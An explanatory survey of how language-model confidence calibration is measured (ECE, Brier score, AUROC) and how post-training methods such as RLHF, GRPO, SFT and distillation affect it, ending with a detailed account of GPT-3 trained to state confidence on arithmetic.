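# Training language models for better-calibrated uncertainty, and whether the calibration carries over to new domains

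## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Someone who asks the model a medical or legal question can then use its confidence to decide which answers to rely on and which to check. Since 2022, researchers have trained models to be better calibrated, usually by marking a model's own answers right or wrong and teaching it to predict the marks. Nobody can grade in advance everything that users will ask, so much of the value of this training depends on whether the improvement carries over to questions outside the fixed set used in training.

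The usual formal definition comes from work on image and text classifiers by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write *c* for the model's confidence in its answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The probability runs over a particular set of questions, so calibration belongs to a model and a question set together. A model can meet the condition on trivia and miss it badly on algebra. (Some papers also speak of "faithful" calibration, which is the match between a model's words and its own internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is true.)

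### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact string. This takes almost no extra computation, but the result depends on phrasing as well as belief. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Even a model certain of the fact must still divide its probability among these wordings.

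Dividing probability among different wordings of the same answer can change which answer a model ranks highest. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, choosing between "USA" and "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. The model gives "USA" the higher probability, but if that option is written as "U.S. of A.", it favors "Canada" because the rarer spelling is an unlikely string. Extra tokens also lower an answer's probability, even when they add nothing to its content (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*). Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems if the model sees the options and answers with a single letter.

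The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the prompt that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and varied only the prompt, across five open models and four question sets. They measured each answer's token probability, averaged so that length did not count. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%.

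A second reading of the model's probabilities gets round the paraphrase problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, let the model propose an answer, show it the question and the answer again, and ask whether the answer is true. In the form that Kapoor and colleagues give, confidence is then

$$\frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}.$$

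All the probability now sits on two fixed words, and the many ways of phrasing "Paris" no longer drain it.

Agreement among samples estimates a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. One asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the writing, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. For free-text answers, someone has to decide which samples agree. Nakkiran and colleagues use another language model to reduce each sample to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The method multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and a model that repeats the same misconception in all ten samples still gets a confidence of 100%.

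The last source is stated (or "verbalized") confidence, where the model writes, for example, "Confidence: 90%" after its answer. This works for any system that outputs text, and it is the only one of these figures ordinary users see. But the number may be unrelated to how often the model is right. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) expected models to need training to state calibrated confidence, because copying human expressions of doubt would reflect human strengths and weaknesses instead of the model's own. For example, GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at multiplying small numbers.

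The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence given before the model works on a question, which estimates how often it would solve that question over many attempts, from confidence given afterwards, which concerns the one answer it has produced. A model that solves a problem half the time may still have good reason to put 95% on a particular attempt if it has checked the solution.

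### Three measures

Suppose a model answers *n* questions. Let *c*ᵢ be its confidence in answer *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of right answers in bin *m*, and conf(*B*ₘ) is the average confidence there. An ECE of zero is a perfect score. Guo and colleagues make the bins equally wide, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an illustrated introduction to the measure, warns that such choices can change the result considerably. Other choices seem to matter more for language models. When Kim and Kang compared the ECE of stated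 confidence with that of token probabilities, changing the estimator moved the difference by at most 0.027. Their rule for marking answers had larger effects. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting an answer that contains it, lowered accuracy, which ECE compares with confidence, by about 0.11 on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

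$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Someone who gives 50% to everything scores 0.25.

AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

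A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. This ability to tell right answers from wrong ones goes by the name of discrimination.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and reports 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. The squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, which gives an average, the Brier score, of 0.33. If the model reported 60% every time instead, its ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24. But its confidence still wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust, because it would be the same for right and wrong answers. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

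Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general form. With constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a*, ECE is |*a* − *q*|, and the Brier score is

$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = (q-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The right-hand side rearranges their formula to split the score into two terms. The term (*q* − *a*)² is the miscalibration, which setting *q* = *a* removes. The term *a*(1 − *a*) does not depend on *q*, and a model can score below it only by giving different confidence to different answers.

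A useful model gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Accuracy is still 60% and ECE is still 0, but the Brier score falls to 0.15 and AUROC rises to 0.81. The table compares these cases with three others, in which the questions or the model's behavior change.

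| Confidence given | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time, harder questions | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 30%, mostly well sorted | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 90% or 30%, same sorting, harder questions | 30% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 90% or 30%, half each at random | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

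A low ECE therefore proves little by itself. Finlay and colleagues make the same point about a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Training can easily produce something close to that, because the model only has to learn roughly how often it is right on the training questions and repeat that figure. Any claim that training taught a model to judge its own answers therefore needs a comparison with a constant-confidence baseline, a single number fixed on the training questions and applied to every test question.

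Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction and tested it on tasks including multiplication and division. They compared its stated confidence with a constant equal to its training accuracy. The Brier scores were nearly the same, 0.155 for the stated confidence and 0.153 for the constant. On their version of ECE the constant did much better, 0.085 against 0.190. A constant is hard to beat when accuracy barely differs between training and test, because its calibration error on the test set is the difference between the two accuracies.

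### When the questions get harder

The constant loses that advantage when accuracy changes. If the 60% model is tested on questions it gets right 30% of the time, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 (third row of the table), even though the model itself hasn't changed. This is accuracy shift, where calibration gets worse only because the proportion of right answers differs between training and test.

A model can lose its calibration this way and keep its discrimination. In the table's fifth row, the model separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, still giving 90% to three in four right answers and only one in eight wrong answers. But right answers are now scarcer, so answers given 90% are right 72% of the time and those given 30% only 11%. ECE rises to 0.19 while AUROC stays at 0.81. In principle the repair is easy, because replacing 90% with 72% and 30% with 11% makes the calibration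 perfect again. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for classifiers, is a repair of this kind. It divides the model's raw scores by one number, fitted on graded examples, before turning them into probabilities. However, the graded examples have to come from the new questions.

No such relabelling helps the model in the last row. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its answers are no more likely to be right when it says 90% than when it says 30%. The best correction is to replace every confidence with 60%. ECE alone cannot separate these failures. It is higher for the constant 60% model on harder questions than for the sorting model, and the same as for the random one, so AUROC and accuracy are needed alongside it.

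Training can improve AUROC while worsening ECE, so a reader needs both figures to judge the result. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state its confidence. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that they had left out of the training. AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

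Differences in accuracy also confound comparisons of calibration between models. Across 40 comparisons of model pairs, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE, so the more accurate model tended to look better calibrated. One of their controls reweights the stronger model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's, and many rankings flip when they apply such controls. The same reweighting would work equally well for comparing one model on two question sets, although it can correct only for differences in accuracy.

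### What counts as a new domain

A result is in-domain if the model is tested on new questions from the datasets it was trained on, and out-of-domain if the questions come from other datasets. Out-of-domain questions can differ from the training data in several ways, and often differ in more than one way within a single test.

A new domain may differ in topic, as when a model trained on trivia faces questions of law. It may also differ in answer format. Kapoor and colleagues isolate this change by removing the options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so that the model has to write out an answer to the same question. Difficulty may also change, in either direction. In the arithmetic study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on a test set of questions with several correct answers, so a model that kept its old confidence would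 have been far too underconfident. A change in difficulty shifts accuracy by definition, and tests of new topics and formats tend to include such a change because they are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones.

Finally, a test may ask for confidence in a way the model was not trained on. Steyvers and colleagues train models to give a numerical confidence in a single answer, then ask them which of two questions they are more likely to get right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a milder test. It introduces a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT and measures the trained confidence in two other ways. When confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the digits that express it, the out-of-domain Brier score fell from 0.312 to 0.228. When the stated confidence was averaged over the samples that agreed on an answer, out-of-domain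 ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.182. Both methods still start from the confidence the model would have written, so they differ only slightly from the training.

### How training can change confidence

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples of the desired output, raising the probability of each target token. To teach a model to state its confidence, designers use targets such as "Confidence: 40%", so they need a way to choose the percentage. Lin and colleagues used the model's measured accuracy on each type of question. Steyvers and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, and used the accuracy associated with that level of agreement.

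Changing all of a large model's weights takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Training adjusts only these two matrices. Kapoor and colleagues use rank 8, so the thin matrices are eight numbers wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix then has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

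In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from target text. A reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the others in its group. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

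That reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer the model was sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then prompted it for its confidence. The model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have had the same scores if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

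To train a model to state calibrated confidence, the reward needs a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model gives *q*, the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as in the worked example, and it is smallest at *q* = *p*. The plain distance between confidence and outcome is not proper. Its expected penalty is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), a straight line in *q*, so for any *p* above one half the penalty is smallest at 100%, and a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate its confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the RLVR reward and prove that, in principle, it does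 not reduce accuracy. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the definition of a proper scoring rule to confidence written as text, where only certain values are available, so a model with a 0.667 chance of being right should do best by writing 67%.

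## How ordinary post-training affects calibration: GPT-4 and later models

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which shows calibration plots for the pre-trained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 side by side.

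OpenAI took the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D on each question in a subset of MMLU, sorted them into bins, and measured how often the options in each bin were correct. ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. These figures include the options the model rejected, so they are not comparable with an ECE for chosen answers alone. For example, a model that always puts 100% on one letter and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.20 on its chosen answers, but 0.10 if the three rejected letters are included.

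A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the worse calibration, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried. But OpenAI disclosed little about the training beyond its use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Readers therefore can't tell from the plots which training step made calibration worse.

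GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on US medical licensing questions. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right.

Outside researchers have found overconfidence in later models too. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. A correction fitted to graded examples removed much of the miscalibration, leaving GPT-4o with an ECE of at most 0.048 on every test set. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared average confidence with accuracy on science questions and found almost all the GPT, Claude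 and Gemini models they tested heavily overconfident. Neither study included the pre-trained versions of these commercial models, so the results don't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

RLHF usually has two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then answers new prompts, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores confidently worded answers higher, the language model will learn to sound confident.

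In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias. They used RewardBench, which has a better and a worse answer for each prompt. They made two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

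The effect on trained models was less consistent. Leng and colleagues trained two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with PPO and tested them on six question sets, with and without written reasoning. They say ordinary PPO harms calibration, but the Llama model's ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. On grade-school math problems with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to nearly 1 both times, as expected from a model that almost always states 100% confidence. AUROC barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52, so the model got better at math but hardly better at recognizing its mistakes.

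Ordinary PPO training included no prompts that asked for a confidence score. When Leng and colleagues added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, the Llama model's ECE was higher after PPO than before it in nine of the twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ECE for direct answers rose only from 0.21 to 0.22, but AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51. The bias seems to do the most harm when the reward model evaluates responses that include confidence scores.

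One of their remedies retrains the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. This cut ECE on the same test to 0.12, bringing the model's confidence closer to its accuracy overall. But its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before PPO, with an AUROC of 0.56.

### Rewards that pay the same for a guess

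RLVR checks answers directly, so it avoids a reward model's preference for confident wording. But its reward of 1 or 0 can still push a model's probabilities to extremes. Suppose a model faces many two-option questions that it cannot tell apart, and option A is right in a share *p* of them. If the model chooses A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = 1 - [\,p + q(1-2p)\,].$$

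The expression in square brackets is the plain-distance penalty from the previous section, so the reward is highest at *q* = 1 whenever *p* is above one half. If A is right 60% of the time, choosing it 60% of the time gives an average reward of 0.52, while always choosing it gives 0.60. Supervised training on the correct letters uses the logarithmic score instead, which is best when the model gives A a probability of 60%.

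In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. They trained on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 prompts from a content-moderation set, then tested each model on those datasets and on a related one not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model.

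| Test set | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (in-domain) | 81%, 0.17 | 81%, 0.06 | 84%, 0.15 |
| OpenBookQA (out-of-domain) | 92%, 0.07 | 92%, 0.04 | 94%, 0.05 |
| OpenAI Moderation (in-domain) | 82%, 0.17 | 88%, 0.04 | 89%, 0.11 |
| XSTest (out-of-domain) | 84%, 0.15 | 87%, 0.07 | 86%, 0.14 |

SFT improved calibration on all four sets, including the two not used in training. GRPO lowered ECE mainly by raising accuracy, and the models' confidence stayed close to 100%. To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models before training. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, the model gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already produces, and these models rarely produced a moderate probability.

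The SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. After a model has written out its reasoning, the final letter may just repeat a conclusion it has already reached. The starting models had also already been through post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that GRPO is the last step in Qwen3's own training. In its experiments on the 4-billion-parameter version, further SFT restored good calibration, while further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. The training data covered all seven test tasks, so these results are evidence only that calibration can be restored in-domain.

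Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the tests used to compare models also encourage guessing. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the argument, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

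This is a better explanation of why models rarely decline to answer than of why they state overconfident numbers. An accuracy-only test ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess, add "Confidence: 10%" and lose no points. The test doesn't reward exaggerated confidence, though it also gives developers no reason to correct it.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Even a reward based on a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The final value, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each output. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that dividing by the standard deviation makes models overconfident when they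 learn to forecast random events.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the forecasts in a group are 70% and the other half are 90%. Each forecast's reward is its negative Brier score, and all are scored against the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
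| Advantage of 90%, no division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 90%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

If the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, the 90% forecast has a negative average advantage, so training correctly discourages it. The forecast loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. But the standard deviation is also four times as large when the event doesn't happen (0.16 against 0.04), so dividing by it makes the loss and the gain equal. Since the event happens more often than not, the overconfident forecast then has a positive average advantage, and training encourages it.

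For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate expected advantage of a forecast. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\frac{p\,(r_1-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)(r_0-\mu_0)}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here *p* is the true probability, *r* the forecast's reward, μ the average reward and σ the typical standard deviation within a group. The subscript 1 means the event happened, and 0 means it did not. As forecasts gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. This favors even higher forecasts, so the bias is self-reinforcing.

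They first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The reward was the logarithmic score. Standard GRPO pushed the forecast for each category to 1% or 99%, whichever was on the right side of 50%, and ended with an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, ECE was 0.002. Accuracy was 75% either way, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem.

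The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B learned to forecast whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. On genetic changes held out from training, GRPO's ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which does not use this division, reached 0.038. The practical difference is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Bereket and Leskovec used the best checkpoints for the other methods but a late one for standard GRPO, whose validation reward had started to fall early in training.

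This mechanism matters for methods that put a scoring rule in the reward. It doesn't explain overconfidence after ordinary RLVR, where the reward never scores a probability. Even for the scoring-rule methods, the example doesn't transfer exactly. When a model rates its own answers, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the confidence figures in that group aren't all scored against the same outcome.

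### Comparing the stages of post-training

Released models usually go through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell which one changed their calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B after pre-training, after SFT, and after a further stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. They suggest this is because DPO, unlike pre-training and SFT, does not use a proper scoring rule.

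Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran a more controlled comparison by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of math problems. The first copy was trained by SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, and the second by GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities at each token. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's predictions concentrated on a few tokens. This measure can rank problems and solutions, but it is not a probability, so ECE doesn't apply.

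The ranking of the methods depended on when Li and colleagues measured the model's confidence. On MATH500, the largest of the four test sets, confidence measured before the model began reasoning predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.61 for the original model, 0.58 after SFT, 0.73 after distillation and 0.26 after GRPO. The GRPO model was usually more confident about problems it went on to fail than about those it solved. But its confidence was the most useful once the solutions were complete. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of its solutions, rather than all of them, raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy by about five points for both the SFT and the distilled models. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on mathematics, so the ranking could differ for other models or subjects.

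Distillation causes another problem when the teacher has information the student lacks. Zhang and colleagues studied a form in which the teacher is the same model with extra help, such as a worked solution. The teacher can be nearly certain because it has seen the solution, and the student learns that certainty without having seen it. Average stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of two models, two task types and two distillation methods. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised it from 90% to 97%.

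Yet accuracy on those questions rose from 31% to 49%, so the model's overconfidence shrank from 59 percentage points to 48. Overconfidence also shrank in the other seven cases, sometimes only slightly. These figures show that distillation mainly left models with most of the overconfidence they already had, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as trapping models in severe overconfidence. Their remedy replaces the confidence in the training text with the share of the student model's own attempts that succeed. Average confidence then ranged from 12 points below accuracy to 23 points above it.

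### Instruction tuning and other languages

SFT can also damage calibration, even though its loss is a proper scoring rule. Yaldiz and colleagues used SFT to teach the correct answers to a narrow set of questions, whereas instruction tuning uses it to teach a model how to respond to many kinds of requests. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three open models on instruction data in widely used languages. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages, many of which were probably not in the tuning data.

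Google's Gemma2-2B changed most. After tuning on one of the instruction sets, its accuracy on the 42-language test rose from 33% to 37%, while its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.32. The overconfidence carried over to Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, where confidence rose but accuracy did not change.

Post-training did not always worsen calibration. Mistral-7B's ECE fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13, on a second test covering 29 languages. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning, and found that it improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

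Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence with label smoothing, an older technique from image classification. Ordinary SFT gives the next token in the training text a target probability of 100%. Label smoothing spreads a small part of that, here 10%, evenly over the whole vocabulary, so training pushes the model less toward extreme probabilities. This lowered Gemma2-2B's ECE on the 42-language test from 0.32 to 0.04, while accuracy stayed at 37%. The smoothing needed no extra data in the less common languages.

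## GPT-3 taught to state its confidence on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, and ran one of the earliest tests of whether such training carries over to new questions. In their preprint, they described this as the first demonstration of a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language, but they left that claim out of the journal version's abstract.

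Mielke, Szlam and colleagues had already explored part of the idea in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). The chatbot they studied answered 29% of a set of trivia questions confidently, but only 14% of those confident answers were right. They trained a separate network to predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether an answer was correct, then used a fine-tuned version of the chatbot to reword the answer with more or less doubt. Lin and colleagues used only one model to write both the answer and the confidence.

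### Turning accuracy into a target

The questions come from CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks that Lin and colleagues built for this purpose. A program generates the questions. Most tasks have several levels, which differ in the number of digits and in number format (1000 or 1,000). Each combination of task and level is a question type, and GPT-3's accuracy varies widely between types, so a well-calibrated model has to vary its confidence too. Smaller models were unsuitable because they got so few answers right that stating 0% confidence every time would have been reasonably calibrated.

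Lin and colleagues set the target confidence for each answer to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, measured on 100 random questions per type. If GPT-3 got 61 right, they put "Confidence: 61%" after all 100 answers, including the 39 wrong ones. With 109 types of addition and subtraction question, this gave about 10,000 training examples.

They also trained a version that expressed confidence with five words, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. They used arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" because these worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest".

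In a slide presentation, Lin and colleagues call GPT-3's accuracy on a question type a "proxy objective" because it only stands in for the chance that a particular answer is right. Their paper gives the example of 10 × 10. GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong, so the correct answer "100" could receive a low target confidence even though this multiplication is easy. A model could match every target by recognizing the question type, without assessing its own answer.

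Such a model would give the same confidence to every answer to a given type of question. On a type that GPT-3 gets right half the time, its Brier score would be 0.25. A model can score lower only by giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones within a type, which the targets discourage.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 towards targets that could conflict with the Brier score on individual answers. If GPT-3 got one of two sampled questions of the same type right, the target for both answers was 50%. Stating 100% confidence in the right answer and 0% in the wrong one would give a perfect Brier score, but training would push both figures towards 50%. During training, GPT-3 kept getting closer to its targets, but its Brier score on the actual outcomes stopped improving, so Lin and colleagues ended the training after about 2,700 examples.

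For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 to predict whether each answer was right and used its probability of "True" as the confidence. This avoids the conflict because every answer has its own label.

### Easier questions and harder ones

Lin and colleagues tested the trained models on two other groups of questions. Questions in the first group, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", have many valid answers and are much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions (median accuracy 65%, against 21%). The second group covers multiplication and division, including remainders, percentages and fractions. These questions have a single right answer and are slightly harder than the training questions. Every comparison used the same answers, so only the confidence differed.

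| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated as a word, fine-tuned | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
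| Constant fixed on the training questions | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On multi-answer questions, the stated number had the best scores by a wide margin. The answer's token probability was a weak baseline, because a model that can name many primes has to divide its probability among them. Constant confidence is a better comparison, and its scores also show how far accuracy shifted. Applying the formulas for constant confidence to those scores gives an average accuracy of about 26% in training, 57% on multi-answer questions, and 18% on multiplication and division.

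The constant was therefore 31 percentage points too low on the multi-answer questions. The fine-tuned model was also underconfident, but less so. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its ECE, so the model's average stated confidence must have been at least 41%. That is at least 15 points above the training average, although no training example showed that these questions were easier.

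Besides learning a higher average confidence, the model tended to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right. Its stated confidence could not have reached a Brier score of 0.220 otherwise, since even a constant of 57%, chosen with knowledge of the test results, would score 0.244.

The results on multiplication and division were much weaker. The constant had a low ECE because accuracy shifted by only 8 or 9 points, but the stated number's ECE was more than twice as high. Its Brier score of 0.155 was also worse than the 0.146 of a constant set to the true accuracy. On these questions, which each had one right answer, GPT-3's token probabilities had the best Brier score of any method, with no training at all.

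The table shows large differences between the number and word versions, although Lin and colleagues describe their performance as similar. The word version clearly beat the constant on multiplication and division, while the number version did not. But on multi-answer questions, the word version's Brier score was 0.290, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time. So whether the training looks successful on a given test depends partly on how the model expresses its confidence.

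### What GPT-3 had learned

Lin and colleagues also tried prompting alone, to find out how much of the ability came from fine-tuning. They put up to 50 training examples in the prompt, each with a question, an answer and a target confidence. They drew new examples for every test question because the model tended to copy the most recent example when the set was fixed. Calibration visibly improved from 25 examples onward, and with 50 it was close to the fine-tuned model's.

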